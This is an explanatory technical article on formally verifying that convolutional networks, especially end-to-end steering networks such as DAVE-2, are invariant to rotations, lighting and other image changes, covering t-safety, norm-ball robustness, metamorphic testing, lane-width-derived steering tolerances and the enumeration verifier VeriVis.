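# Verifying that convolutional networks are invariant to rotation, lighting and other image changes, with steering networks as the main case

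## What does it mean to verify that a network is invariant?

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that computes an output from an image, such as a label for the object in the picture or an angle for a car's steering wheel. Many changes to the image should not change the output. A stop sign is still a stop sign when the camera tilts by two degrees, and a bend in the road needs the same steering in sunshine as under cloud. A network is invariant to such a change if its output stays the same. Engineers usually check this by altering some test images and running the network on them, which covers only the alterations they tried. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that the output stays the same for every alteration in a stated range, such as all of the infinitely many rotation angles between −2 and 2 degrees.

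Training a network to be accurate does not provide such a proof. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes verification as a separate step that takes a finished network f and tries to prove a statement of the form "if the input lies in this set, the output lies in that set". Someone has to define both sets, which nobody can do for many of the properties we would like to prove. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), Bollig observes that a formula for which pictures show a dog is incredibly hard to write, and that anyone who had one would probably not need the network. Invariance can be stated without defining a dog, because it only requires the network to give the same answer for the tilted picture as for the straight one.

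### Images, networks and transformation families

The network receives a grey-scale image as an array of numbers, one per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Many systems store whole numbers from 0 to 255 instead, and a colour image has three such arrays. Each handwritten digit in MNIST, a standard test collection, is an image of 28 by 28 pixels, so it can be treated as 784 numbers, or one point in a 784-dimensional space.

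Once training has fixed its weights, the network is an ordinary function on such arrays. *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2018) describes it as a chain of layers, each applied to the output of the one before. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. It then replaces negative sums with zero, an operation called ReLU, and keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The final layer combines the remaining values. A classifier computes one score per class and returns the class with the highest score. A steering network outputs a single number, the steering value. Predicting a numerical value like this is called regression.

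T(x; c) denotes the image produced by changing an image x by an amount c. For a rotation, c is the angle. For a change of contrast and brightness, c is a pair of numbers (μ, ν), and each pixel value p becomes μp + ν. The transformation family of x is the set of all images T(x; c) for c in a stated range C. When an image is rotated, the centre of a new pixel usually falls between pixels of the original, so its value is usually computed by bilinear interpolation, which takes a weighted mean of the four nearest pixels. A proof about "rotation by two degrees" therefore concerns a particular computation on an array rather than a physical camera.

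### Two exact requirements

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, stated the requirement in one form for classifiers and another for regression. Let f(x, k) be the set of the k highest-scoring classes for image x. A classifier is k-safe for x if

f(T(x; c), 1) ⊆ f(x, k) for every c in C.

In words, the top answer for each transformed image must be among the top k answers for the original. With k = 1 the label may not change at all, which is the property that Kouvaros and Lomuscio call local transformational robustness. With k = 5 the label may change, but only to a class that was already in the original's top five. A regression network is t-safe for x if

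|f(T(x; c)) − f(x)| ≤ t for every c in C.

Pei and colleagues were thinking of a self-driving car, whose steering angle should stay similar for the same road in different light. The number t is the steering tolerance, and its choice depends on driving rather than mathematics.

Both definitions compare the network's output on a changed image with its own output on x, so a network can satisfy them and still be wrong. A classifier that labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign at every angle is 1-safe for that image. A steering network that always outputs zero is t-safe for every image and every t, even though it is useless for driving. The outputs of a t-safe network on two versions of the same frame can also differ by as much as 2t, as happens when the darkest version moves the steering by t to the left and the brightest moves it by t to the right.

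Some changes should alter the output in a predictable way, a property called equivariance. For example, if M mirrors a road image left to right, the steering should change sign, so f(Mx) = −f(x). Bollig describes both invariance and equivariance for functions whose inputs can be reordered. An invariant function returns the same output when its inputs are reordered, while an equivariant function returns its output reordered in the same way.

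### One image or every image

The requirements above are local: they cover only the transformed versions of one given image. A global property applies the same requirement to every possible input. Two small networks from Bollig, each with two inputs and three hidden units, illustrate the difference. The first computes exactly the larger of its two inputs, so swapping them never changes the output, and a line of algebra proves this for all inputs. The second has different weights. Swapping its inputs from (3, 2) to (2, 3) changes the output from 3.049 to 3.052, while swapping (4, 93) to (93, 4) changes it from 92.79 to 96.55. With a tolerance of 0.01, this network is t-safe under swapping at (3, 2) but unsafe at (4, 93), and the failure cannot be inferred from the local result at (3, 2).

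In a local property, x is fixed, so one run of the network gives f(x) and the verifier only has to reason about the transformed input. Global properties are harder to prove because x varies too, so the verifier must compare two runs of the network on two related unknown inputs. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) therefore treats global robustness as a relational specification and defines it over a whole box of inputs.

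A strict global property can also be too strong. Suppose a digit classifier had to keep its label under every rotation of up to 5 degrees, for every possible image. Each rotated image is itself a possible image, so the label would have to stay the same after another 5-degree rotation. After 36 such rotations a 6 becomes a 9, and the classifier would have to give both the same label. Designers want something between a local property and a strict global one. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as robustness around all the "relevant" inputs, but nobody has a formula for the set of relevant road scenes. Both Pei and colleagues and Kouvaros and Lomuscio limited their methods to local properties.

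### Proof, search and sampling

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and returns true, false or unknown. It is sound if every property it reports as true is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always produces either a proof or a counterexample. For an invariance property, a counterexample is a value of c that breaks the requirement. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use "complete" in a weaker sense, for a verifier that returns true whenever the property is true. By their definition, a program that searches for counterexamples and returns true when it finds none is complete, because a true property has no counterexamples, but it is unsound. Testing is much like this, since one failing angle disproves invariance but even a thousand passing angles do not prove it.

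Sound verifiers for classifiers commonly work with margins, the score of the original class minus the score of each rival. If all margins stay positive over the whole family, the label cannot change. Finding the smallest margin exactly takes a lot of computation, so an incomplete verifier computes a lower bound instead. If the smallest margin is 0.3, a lower bound of 0.1 proves the property, but a lower bound of −0.2 leaves the verdict "unknown" even though the property is true. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) identifies branch and bound as the standard way to make such methods complete. The verifier splits the problem into smaller pieces and bounds each piece again until it has settled them all. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* notes that the running time of complete verifiers grows exponentially in the worst case, while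 incomplete ones lose too much precision on deep networks. Networks beyond a few million neurons remain a challenge, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*.

Soundness is normally proved for an algorithm and an idealised network with exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues prove that it need not hold for the deployed network, where rounding and the order of additions affect the result. A verifier's code can also be wrong. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the report on an annual contest between verifiers, lists 437 results from one tool, SobolBox, as incorrect or lacking a counterexample.

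A statistical guarantee is stronger than testing alone but weaker than a proof. Suppose a network fails on one thousandth of the angles in a range. A thousand angles drawn at random will miss every failure about 37 per cent of the time, since 0.999 to the power of 1,000 is roughly 0.37. If all thousand pass, an engineer may claim with 99 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.5 per cent of the angles fail, provided that the angles met in use follow the same distribution as the sample. This still allows rare failures, which a proof would exclude. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) approximates the set of inputs that satisfy the requirement and estimates what proportion they make up, as a complement to worst-case analysis. Pei and colleagues expected that only a probabilistic check would be feasible for very large families of changes, such as all combinations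 of light and shadow on an object.

Results for a whole network usually come as a certified share, the percentage of test images for which the verifier proved the property and the network's answer is correct. The second condition excludes images that the network consistently gets wrong, such as a stop sign that it always classifies as a speed limit. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) counts robust cases this way. The set of images used as the denominator varies between papers. Kouvaros and Lomuscio used 100 digits that their network already classified correctly. For zooming by a factor from 2 to 3, within 200 seconds per digit, their tool proved invariance for 4 digits, found the network not robust on 90 and left 6 undecided. A low certified share can result from a fragile network or from a verifier that ran out of time,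 and here the cause was plainly the network.

### Why robustness over a norm ball is a different property

Most verifiers have worked with another set of images, the norm ball, which contains all images whose distance from x, in a chosen norm, is at most a radius ε. In the maximum norm, the distance between two images is the largest difference at any single pixel, so the ball contains every image made by changing each pixel of x independently by up to ε. The ball models adversarial attacks, in which someone picks tiny pixel changes to flip the label. In their own scheme, Pei and colleagues treat the ball as the special case T(x; c) = x + c, where c is an array as large as the image. For an MNIST digit, c has 784 free parameters, while a rotation has one.

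A norm-ball proof implies invariance whenever the ball contains the transformation family. This works well for small changes in brightness, since adding 0.05 to every pixel stays inside a maximum-norm ball of radius 0.05. It fails for geometric changes, because even a small shift can require a very large ball. If the left half of an image is black and the right half is white, shifting it one pixel to the right turns one column from white to black. The maximum-norm distance between the two images is then 1, the full range of a pixel. The ball of radius 1 contains every possible image, so a classifier that keeps its label over that ball gives every image the same label.

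A half-pixel shift is hardly better, because bilinear interpolation turns the column grey, at a distance of 0.5 from the original. The ball of radius 0.5 around any purely black-and-white picture contains the image in which every pixel equals 0.5. If two such pictures have different labels, that image lies in both of their balls, so no classifier can be robust at this radius around both. But the shifts form a curve with a single parameter, and a classifier could easily be constant along it.

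Kouvaros and Lomuscio argued in 2018 that norm-ball notions cannot capture affine changes (such as shifts and scalings) or photometric ones, because a radius wide enough to include the transformed images also includes images that people can tell apart. In their example, a brightened digit lies at maximum-norm distance 17.16 from the original, while a digit covered in random noise lies closer, at 16.02. This example is weaker than the black-and-white edge, because it uses only one digit and the noisy version is ambiguous rather than clearly something else. The argument has still held up, and Durand and colleagues repeat it in 2026, adding that the oversized ball produces bounds too loose to prove anything.

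The same holds for ordinary pictures. In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) scaled, rotated and shifted the whole test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. None of the transformed images fell inside the customary balls around the originals in any of three norms. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) plots the distance between an image and its shifted copy against the size of the shift, and shows that the distance is not near zero even for small shifts.

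In trained networks, too, robustness to pixel noise does not imply robustness to rotations and shifts, or the reverse. Rowe and colleagues trained one MNIST network to resist pixel noise and another to resist rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to 3 pixels, then attacked both. The noise-trained network kept 95.88 per cent accuracy under the noise attack but only 0.57 per cent under rotations and shifts. The rotation-trained network scored 96.63 per cent under rotations and shifts but only 0.18 per cent under noise. On CIFAR-10, a noise-trained network scored 15.50 per cent under rotations and shifts, worse than the 25.94 per cent of an ordinarily trained one. The low accuracies are reliable evidence of weakness because each failure is an actual counterexample. The high accuracies are only upper limits because these are attacks rather than proofs, and the search for bad rotations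 tried only a grid of 300 combinations per image.

There is still a case for norm balls. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) cites findings that norm-ball robustness can improve other kinds of robustness, although the CIFAR-10 figures contradict this for rotations and shifts. Its more useful point here is that an interval of angles is a one-dimensional norm ball, even though the rotated images themselves do not form one. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) had already searched for counterexamples over angles and shifts instead of pixels. A verifier can also work with these parameters by treating T as extra layers in front of the network and checking how f(T(x; c)) behaves as c crosses its interval. This is not easy even with one parameter, because a pixel's value can rise and fall as c changes. In an example from Durand and colleagues, a single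 pixel of a traffic-sign picture goes from black to white to grey while the camera turns through ten degrees.

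## Which image changes should leave steering unchanged, and how far may it move?

An invariance property for a steering network should include an image change only if the change does not affect the correct steering. The tolerance t, which limits how far the network's steering may move, must be small enough to keep the car in its lane.

### DAVE-2: from camera image to steering command

Three of the four driving networks that Pei and colleagues checked derive from DAVE-2, a system from the chip maker NVIDIA. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes DAVE-2 as end-to-end, meaning that a single network turns the pixels of one front camera image into a steering command, with no separate program for finding lane markings or planning a path. The network has a fixed layer that normalises the image, then five convolutional layers, then three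 fully connected layers, in which every unit computes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs. It has about 250,000 parameters.

The network outputs 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. Driving straight means an infinite radius, so the output is zero. The output is negative for left turns and positive for right turns, so a right-hand bend with a radius of 100 metres calls for 0.01. Bojarski and colleagues chose 1/r because it does not depend on a particular car's geometry.

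"End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars" describes a network trained on about 72 hours of human driving, recorded by day and night in sun, fog, snow and rain. Training minimised the mean squared difference between the network's steering command and the driver's. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the network steered about 98 per cent of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. The paper's conclusion lists methods for verifying robustness among the work still to do.

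Human drivers seldom stray from their lane, so the recordings held few images of a car that needed to recover. A car steered by a network trained only on these recordings would slowly drift off the road. Bojarski and colleagues therefore added images showing the car shifted from the lane centre or turned away from the direction of the road. They took some from cameras mounted to the left and right and produced the rest by warping recorded images. They gave each new image a new steering label, the command that would return the car to the right position and direction within two seconds. If they had kept the old labels, the network would have learned not to steer back when the car was off course.

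### Light, roll, yaw and sideways shift

A change in brightness or contrast doesn't move the car or the road, so the steering should stay the same. The same goes for fog, because although a careful driver slows down in it, a slower car needs roughly the same wheel angle for the same bend.

The allowed changes must still leave the road visible. If they include enough darkening to turn every frame black, a frame from a left-hand bend and one from a right-hand bend become the same image, for which the network has only one output. The network can then be t-safe for both frames only if its commands for the original frames differ by at most 2t, which is too little to steer through both bends.

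Whether a camera rotation should change the steering depends on the axis of rotation. Roll is rotation about the viewing axis, as when a bracket works loose, and it turns the picture in its own plane. The car still points along the road, so a small roll should leave the steering almost unchanged. Yaw is rotation about the vertical axis, which happens whenever the car turns. The car then points away from the road and has to steer back.

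Toromanoff, Wirbel and colleagues (2018), in *End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera*, give an explicit rule for how much steering should change. When they generate an image with an extra sideways offset Δe and an extra heading error Δθ, they add K_e(v)Δe + K_θΔθ to the human driver's steering-wheel angle. On their test cars, K_θ is 5.3 and K_e is inversely proportional to the speed v. A yaw of 2 degrees therefore requires a change of 10.6 degrees at the steering wheel, and a network proven to ignore that yaw would be faulty. A roll of 2 degrees requires roughly no change.

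Yaw mostly shifts the scene sideways in the image. Toromanoff and colleagues project their images onto a cylinder, which makes the shift exactly proportional to the yaw angle. Pei and colleagues required driving networks, as well as classifiers, to be invariant when the image shifts by up to 10 pixels, which is a problem for sideways shifts. If the camera's view is about 60 degrees wide, a sideways shift of 10 pixels in a 100-pixel image looks like a yaw of roughly 6 degrees, which by Toromanoff's rule calls for about 32 degrees at the steering wheel. In one violation that Pei and colleagues print, a network's steering went from 3.7 degrees left to 27 degrees right after a shift. If the shift was large and moved the road to the right, this could have been the correct response. The steering should ignore a vertical shift, though, because it resembles the nose of the car dipping over a bump.

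On flat ground, moving the whole car sideways shears the image of the road horizontally. If the camera is at height h and moves sideways by d, each point of the road shifts in the image by d/h times its distance below the horizon, so points near the horizon hardly move and points near the bonnet move a lot. According to Toromanoff and colleagues, another group used sheared images to teach a network to correct a sideways offset.

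When only the road directly ahead is visible, a small roll also looks much like a shear. With the camera 1.2 metres above the road, a roll of 2 degrees shifts the lane markings about as much as a sideways move of 4 centimetres. The tilted horizon and the leaning trees and poles reveal the roll, but a network that relies mainly on the road's appearance may steer as if the car had moved. Requiring zero change in steering under roll would therefore be unreasonable.

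### Mirroring and other prescribed changes

If correct steering changes in a known way, a verifier can check for that change instead. With s = f(x) as the steering for the original image, the requirement becomes

|f(T(x; c)) − g(s, c)| ≤ t for every c in C,

where g gives the steering that the changed image calls for. Choosing g(s, c) = s gives back invariance. For yaw and sideways shift, g adds Toromanoff's correction to s. That correction depends on speed, which a network like DAVE-2 does not receive as an input, so the property has to assume one.

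Mirroring an image should reverse the steering value, so g(s) = −s and the requirement becomes |f(Mx) + f(x)| ≤ t, where Mx is the mirrored image. A symmetrical image, for which Mx = x, must therefore produce a steering value within t/2 of zero. Mirroring has no continuous parameter, so checking it for one image takes only two runs of the network. A verifier is useful when the property combines mirroring with a range of brightness, or covers a whole set of images.

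The sign rule works for keeping to a marked lane, but it can fail on a two-way road. Where traffic drives on the right, mirroring the image puts the car on the left. A network that has learned to stay on the right should then steer towards the right-hand lane, which is not the opposite of its original steering. Pei and colleagues left mirroring out of their checks on driving networks, calling it unrealistic.

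### Metamorphic testing

Software testers used such relations before verifiers did. Testing a program normally requires knowing the correct output for each test input, but nobody can write down the correct steering angle for every possible picture. Metamorphic testing avoids the need for correct outputs by checking a relation between the outputs of several runs. *DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with the sine function, where a tester who does not know sin(2) can still check that sin(−2) = −sin(2). The paper's general form allows any prescribed change in the output, which would include mirroring, but its driving tests only check that the steering stays the same.

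Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, applied the method to three steering networks that had done well in a contest run by Udacity, an online education company. They changed the brightness, contrast, blur, position, scale, shear and rotation of road images, and added fog and rain effects. Since a car can safely tolerate small variations in steering, they reported an error only if

(θ̂ − θ_t)² > λ · MSE,

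where θ̂ is the human driver's angle, θ_t is the network's output for the changed image, MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images, and λ is a number the tester picks.

Unlike t-safety, this test compares the network with a human, so a network that always outputs zero would fail on bends. But a less accurate network has a larger MSE and so is allowed larger errors. Chauffeur, one of the three networks, had an MSE of 0.06, so with λ = 5 it could be wrong by 0.55 (the square root of 0.3) before the test reported a violation, whereas Pei and colleagues allowed a change of only 0.1. The number of violations also depends heavily on λ. For the simple changes, with their other settings fixed, Tian and colleagues counted 23,391 violations at λ = 1, 330 at λ = 5 and 3 at λ = 10.

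Tian and colleagues knew that a large rotation can change the correct steering, so they kept only the simple changes under which the network's mean squared error stayed close to its original value. This filter removes many false alarms, but it can also hide real faults. If a network fails on nearly every image rotated by 6 degrees, its average error rises and the filter drops that rotation from the count. Some doubtful cases also remain. Tian and colleagues tested rotations from 3 to 30 degrees and shears from 0.1 to 1.0. With a camera 1.2 metres above the road, a shear about the horizon in that range imitates a sideways move of 12 centimetres to 1.2 metres, and a good network should steer to correct for it. After inspecting the reported errors by hand, they judged 130 to be false alarms.

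Zhang and colleagues criticised these images as unrealistic because the rain was a set of lines drawn over the picture. They trained an image generator on Udacity frames and on online videos of snow and heavy rain, then used it to turn sunny frames into snowy or rainy ones. They counted an inconsistency whenever the steering changed by more than a fixed bound, the same comparison as in t-safety, and found thousands. Their pictures look more convincing, but the generator is not guaranteed to keep the bend of the road exactly where it was. It also produces only one snowy picture per frame, with no way to set the amount of snow.

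Both groups tested samples of cases, and neither claimed a proof. Tian and colleagues say their method gives no theoretical guarantees. A verifier can still use the same relations and check every c in a range instead of ten values, provided that the relation is correct and the tolerance is meaningful for how the car drives.

### From lane width to steering tolerance

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, derive a tolerance from lane width. They drove a Tesla Model 3 in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the car, including its mirrors, is 2.164 metres wide, so a centred car has (3.5 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 metres of room on each side.

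To turn this distance into an angle they use the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and assumes that the tyres do not slip sideways. Let L be the wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear axles, and let δ be the angle of the front wheels in radians. At speed v the car's heading changes at the rate

(v/L) · tan δ ≈ vδ/L.

Now suppose the steering is wrong by a constant amount Δδ. After t seconds (t is time here, not the tolerance) the heading is wrong by vΔδt/L. The car then moves sideways at v times this heading error, or v²Δδt/L. Adding up this sideways motion from time 0 to time T gives the offset

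y = v²T²Δδ/(2L).

This is the school formula ½aT² for distance under constant acceleration, with a sideways acceleration a = v²Δδ/L. Solving for the steering error that uses up all the room gives

Δδ = 2Ly/(v²T²).

Ghalan and colleagues use v = 8.94 metres per second (20 miles per hour), L = 3.005 metres and T = 1.85 seconds. With y = 0.668 metres, the tolerance is 0.0147 radians, or about 0.84 degrees at the front wheels. Steering in their simulated car is a fraction of a 70-degree limit, so the tolerance becomes 0.0120 in those units. With this steering error, the car travels 16.5 metres in 1.85 seconds and ends up pointing 4.6 degrees off course, with its side on the lane marking.

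The least certain number here is T, the time for which an error persists before the car corrects it or leaves the lane. Ghalan and colleagues fitted T to their simulated highway, using the steering error at which laps began to fail, rather than deriving it from physics. They then reused it on another road. The tolerance is inversely proportional to the square of T, so 1.5 seconds, roughly a human driver's reaction time to a surprise, would raise it to 1.28 degrees, while the two seconds that DAVE-2's training labels allow for recovery would lower it to 0.72. Ghalan and colleagues report that varying T by a factor of 1.7 changes none of the highway verdicts, so its exact value is less of a concern for that road.

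The derivation also assumes that the car starts centred and that the disturbance can use all of the available room. If the car is already 0.3 metres off centre, only 0.368 metres remain on that side and the tolerance falls to 0.46 degrees.

The limit of 0.0120 applies to a steady error. A steering error that lasts only one frame hardly moves the car sideways, so Ghalan and colleagues compare the limit with the average deviation along the road. Proving t-safety for every frame with t = 0.0120 would also keep that average within the limit, but this is stricter than necessary to keep the car in its lane.

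### What t = 0.1 means

Pei and colleagues used t = 0.1 for their driving networks and gave no unit. This looks about eight times looser than 0.0120, but the two numbers can be compared only if they measure the same thing. The networks learned from Udacity's recordings, and published accounts of those recordings disagree:

- *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (2019) gives the labels as 1/r, with r in metres.
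- Tian and colleagues describe front-wheel angles of up to 25 degrees either way, divided by 25 to give values between −1 and 1.
- *Controlling Steering Angle for Cooperative Self-driving Vehicles* (2019) describes steering-wheel angles and plots them in radians.

The networks' errors help to choose between these interpretations. Pei and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.058 for Rambo, one of the contest's best entries, which means a typical error of 0.24. If the output were 1/r, an error that size would be the difference between driving straight and driving in a circle with a radius of about 4 metres, tighter than an ordinary car can turn. If it were a front-wheel angle in radians, the typical error would be 14 degrees, far too much for a leading entry. On Tian's scale it would be 6 degrees, which is still large. If it were a steering-wheel angle in radians, the 14 degrees would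 move the front wheels by less than one degree, because a typical car's steering gear reduces the driver's movement by a factor of about 15.

Tian's account deserves some weight, since Pei and Jana worked on both papers. However, the sample outputs that Pei and colleagues print reach 44 degrees, well beyond a 25-degree limit. A steering-wheel angle in radians is the most likely reading, which makes t = 0.1 about 5.7 degrees at the steering wheel. The choice matters a great deal for the car, as the bicycle model shows for a steady error of 0.1 with the speed, wheelbase and T of Ghalan and colleagues:

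| Reading of t = 0.1 | Angle at the front wheels | Sideways drift in 1.85 s |
|---|---|---|
| Steering-wheel angle in radians, 15:1 gear | 0.38° | 0.3 m |
| Fraction of a 25° front-wheel limit | 2.5° | 2.0 m |
| Front-wheel angle in radians | 5.7° | 4.6 m |
| 1/r, in units of 1/metre | 17° | more than 10 m |

With t = 0.1, the car stays within its 0.668 metres of room only if t refers to the steering wheel. In that case, t is stricter than Ghalan and colleagues' limit of 0.84 degrees. Even on this most favourable reading, the error of 0.55 that Tian's test allows Chauffeur would move the car 1.7 metres, so passing the test does not show that the car would stay in its lane.

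### Why the tolerance depends on speed

The drift from a given steering error grows with the square of the speed, because the car turns faster and also covers more ground while pointing the wrong way. At 8.94 metres per second, t = 0.1 at the steering wheel leads to 0.3 metres of drift. At about 13.3 metres per second (30 miles per hour) the drift uses up all 0.668 metres, and at 30 metres per second, a motorway speed, it is 3.4 metres, almost a full lane. For any fixed tolerance above zero, the formula gives a speed at which an error of that size takes the car out of its lane.

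Changing the output to 1/r, as in DAVE-2, removes the wheelbase from the formula but not the speed. At 8.94 metres per second, the 0.668 metres of room allow an error of about 0.0049 per metre, which is the difference between a straight road and a bend with a radius of 205 metres. At twice the speed, the allowed error is a quarter of that. If T stays constant, so does the allowed sideways acceleration, at 2 × 0.668/1.85² = 0.39 metres per second squared. An engineer could therefore fix this acceleration and compute t from the highest speed at which the network will be allowed to steer.

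## Can every transformed image be checked one by one?

Once an engineer has chosen the image changes and the tolerance t, the most direct way to prove t-safety is to run the network on every image in the transformation family. Even rotation produces only finitely many different images of a given size, although any range of angles contains infinitely many values, because a stored image has whole-number pixel values at whole-number positions. In 2017 two research groups built verifiers based on this observation.

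### DLV: a search in small steps

*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2017) describes DLV, a tool for checking image classifiers. The user specifies a region around an image in which a person would give every picture the same label. DLV explores this region in steps called manipulations, each of which raises or lowers some of the image's values by a fixed amount. A ladder is a chain of manipulations from the original image to the edge of the region. The network passes if it gives the same label to every image on every ladder.

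The label could still change and change back between the two ends of a step. Huang and colleagues prove that the search covers the whole region if every step is minimal, meaning that any point between its ends has the same label as at least one end. They concede that computing minimal steps is impractical. With stored images, though, the user can shrink the steps to one grey level, which leaves no other stored image in between.

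If each pixel of an MNIST digit can go up one level, go down one level or stay the same, there are 3^784 versions of the digit, or about 10^374, which is too many to check one by one. DLV therefore selects a few values, those furthest from the average, and divides them into groups that it treats as independent. It also extends the search to the hidden layers with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. Exact calculation made the steps in these layers so small that the search took too long, so Huang and colleagues used an approximation with adjustable precision. If DLV finds no misclassification in a large network, this is a proof only for the selected values, and only if the groups are independent and the approximation misses nothing.

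Huang and colleagues suggest that a manipulation could model a scratch or a different camera angle. But the manipulations DLV chooses automatically only add or subtract a fixed amount, so the region it searches is more like a norm ball over a few values than a family of rotations. A later version, SDLV, applies the approach to steering networks.

### VeriVis: one run for each different image

Pei and colleagues enumerate angles instead of pixel values. Their tool, VeriVis, needs only the network's outputs, so it also works on commercial image-recognition services whose weights are secret. It assumes nearest-pixel rounding, in which each pixel of the rotated image copies the original pixel closest to the position it came from. As the angle grows, this position moves along a circle, and the copied pixel changes only when the position crosses a line midway between two rows or two columns of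 pixels. The whole image stays the same until some pixel's position crosses such a line, so one run of the network checks every angle between two consecutive crossings.

In a 3 by 3 image, for example, the pixels can have coordinates −1, 0 and 1 in each direction. The middle pixel, at (0, 0), never changes. When the image turns clockwise by an angle θ, the edge pixel at (1, 0) takes its value from the position (cos θ, sin θ). This position rounds to (1, 0) until sin θ reaches 0.5 at 30°, then to the corner (1, 1) until cos θ falls to 0.5 at 60°, and then to (0, 1).

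The corner pixel at (1, 1) is √2 from the centre and starts at 45°, so the horizontal coordinate of its source is √2 · cos(45° + θ). This falls to 0.5 at about 24.3° and to −0.5 at about 65.7°. By symmetry, the other edge and corner pixels change at the same angles. Between 0° and 90° there are therefore five arrangements:

| Angle | Each edge pixel copies | Each corner pixel copies |
|---|---|---|
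| 0° to 24.3° | itself | itself |
| 24.3° to 30° | itself | a neighbouring edge pixel |
| 30° to 60° | a neighbouring corner | a neighbouring edge pixel |
| 60° to 65.7° | the next edge pixel | a neighbouring edge pixel |
| 65.7° to 90° | the next edge pixel | the next corner |

For larger images, VeriVis computes the crossings of every pixel, merges them into one sorted list of what Pei and colleagues call critical parameter values, and runs the network once for each value. The list depends only on the image size and the range of angles, so it can be reused for every image of that size and for every network.

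The formula they print for the angle appears to contain a mistake. For a pixel at (i, j) that reaches a crossing at (i′, j′), it reads

c = arccos[(ij + i′j′) / (√(i² + j²) · √(i′² + j′²))].

The numerator should be the dot product ii′ + jj′. The paper's example takes the pixel at (1, 0) to the crossing at (√3/2, 1/2). The dot product gives the correct angle of 30°, but the printed formula gives 64.3°. This may be only a misprint, since the paper's description of the crossings is right.

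The choice of which angles to test matters more. At exactly 30° in the small example, the source of every edge pixel lies halfway between two original pixels. If halves round upward, only two of the four edge pixels change, so the image at 30° differs from both the image in the interval before it and the image in the interval after it. Running the network only at the crossing angles can therefore miss the images in between. Pei and colleagues define critical values so that this cannot happen, but the crossing angles they describe do not meet the definition. A correct version also runs the network at one angle inside each interval, which at most roughly doubles the work.

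Enumeration has an advantage over most other proofs because it runs the deployed network itself. If the checks use the same hardware as the car and group images the same way, they avoid the gap that Szász and colleagues found between an idealised network and the deployed one.

### How many images are there?

Pei and colleagues give upper limits on how the number of cases grows with the number of pixels, n. For rotation, the number grows at most in proportion to n², written O(n²), because each of the n pixels can reach at most n positions. Shearing, which has a horizontal and a vertical parameter, has a limit of O(n³). For brightness, the limit is O(1), so it does not depend on image size, because adding a whole number to pixel values between 0 and 255 allows only 511 different amounts.

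The limit for rotation is well above the actual number of critical angles. A turn from −2° to 2° covers 0.0698 radians, so a pixel at horizontal distance a and vertical distance b from the centre crosses about 0.0698 · (a + b) lines. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a and b both average 56, which gives an average of 7.8 crossings for each of the 50,176 pixels. Pixels a quarter turn apart cross lines at the same angles, so we divide the total by four and get about 98,000 critical angles. Pei and colleagues list at most 95,496 in their table of cases.

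The same estimate for 299 by 299 pixels is about 233,000, which is close to the 225,552 in the table. Pei and colleagues give 95,496 for this size in their introduction, so that figure is probably for the smaller size. These counts grow in proportion to n^1.5, more slowly than the official limit.

### What VeriVis found in steering networks

Pei and colleagues tested six classifiers trained on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), five commercial services and four steering networks. They defined twelve properties, one for each kind of image change, and used ten images per property. The classifiers had to keep their top label (k = 1) and the steering networks had to stay within t = 0.1. The results for Rambo, which takes images of 192 by 256 pixels, cover every change except mirroring:

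| Change | Range | Growth limit | Most cases per image | Average violations | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | ±2° | O(n²) | 106,722 | 7,818.5 | 242.1 |
| Shear | ±0.01 | O(n³) | 238,824 | 5,561.2 | 596.6 |
| Scaling | 0.99 to 1.01 | O(n²) | 230,580 | 4,286.1 | 596.1 |
| Shift | ±10 pixels | O(n) | 400 | 23.6 | 3.0 |
| Covering part of the image | any position | O(n) | 40,592 | 65.4 | 81.2 |
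| Brightness | ±100 levels | O(1) | 200 | 89.7 | 1.6 |
| Contrast | factor 0.5 to 2 | O(1) | 32,512 | 11,935.9 | 75.1 |
| Blur by averaging | 2 to 10 pixels | O(n) | 9 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| Blur by median | 2 to 10 pixels | O(n) | 4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Erosion (local minimum) | 2 to 5 pixels | O(n) | 4 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Dilation (local maximum) | 2 to 5 pixels | O(n) | 4 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Violation counts are misleading without the number of cases. Rambo has 87 times as many violations under rotation as under brightness, but violations make up about 7 per cent of its rotation cases and 45 per cent of its brightness levels. Image size also distorts comparisons of counts between networks, because it affects the number of critical angles. The three networks derived from DAVE-2 take images of 100 by 100 pixels, which have at most 8,370 critical angles. They average 1,207, 1,722.2 and 372.8 rotation violations,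 or about 14, 21 and 4 per cent of that maximum. Rambo's count is far higher than all three, but its share is lower than two of theirs. The contrast shares are less certain, because the limit of 32,512 appears to count equal factors such as 1/2 and 2/4 separately.

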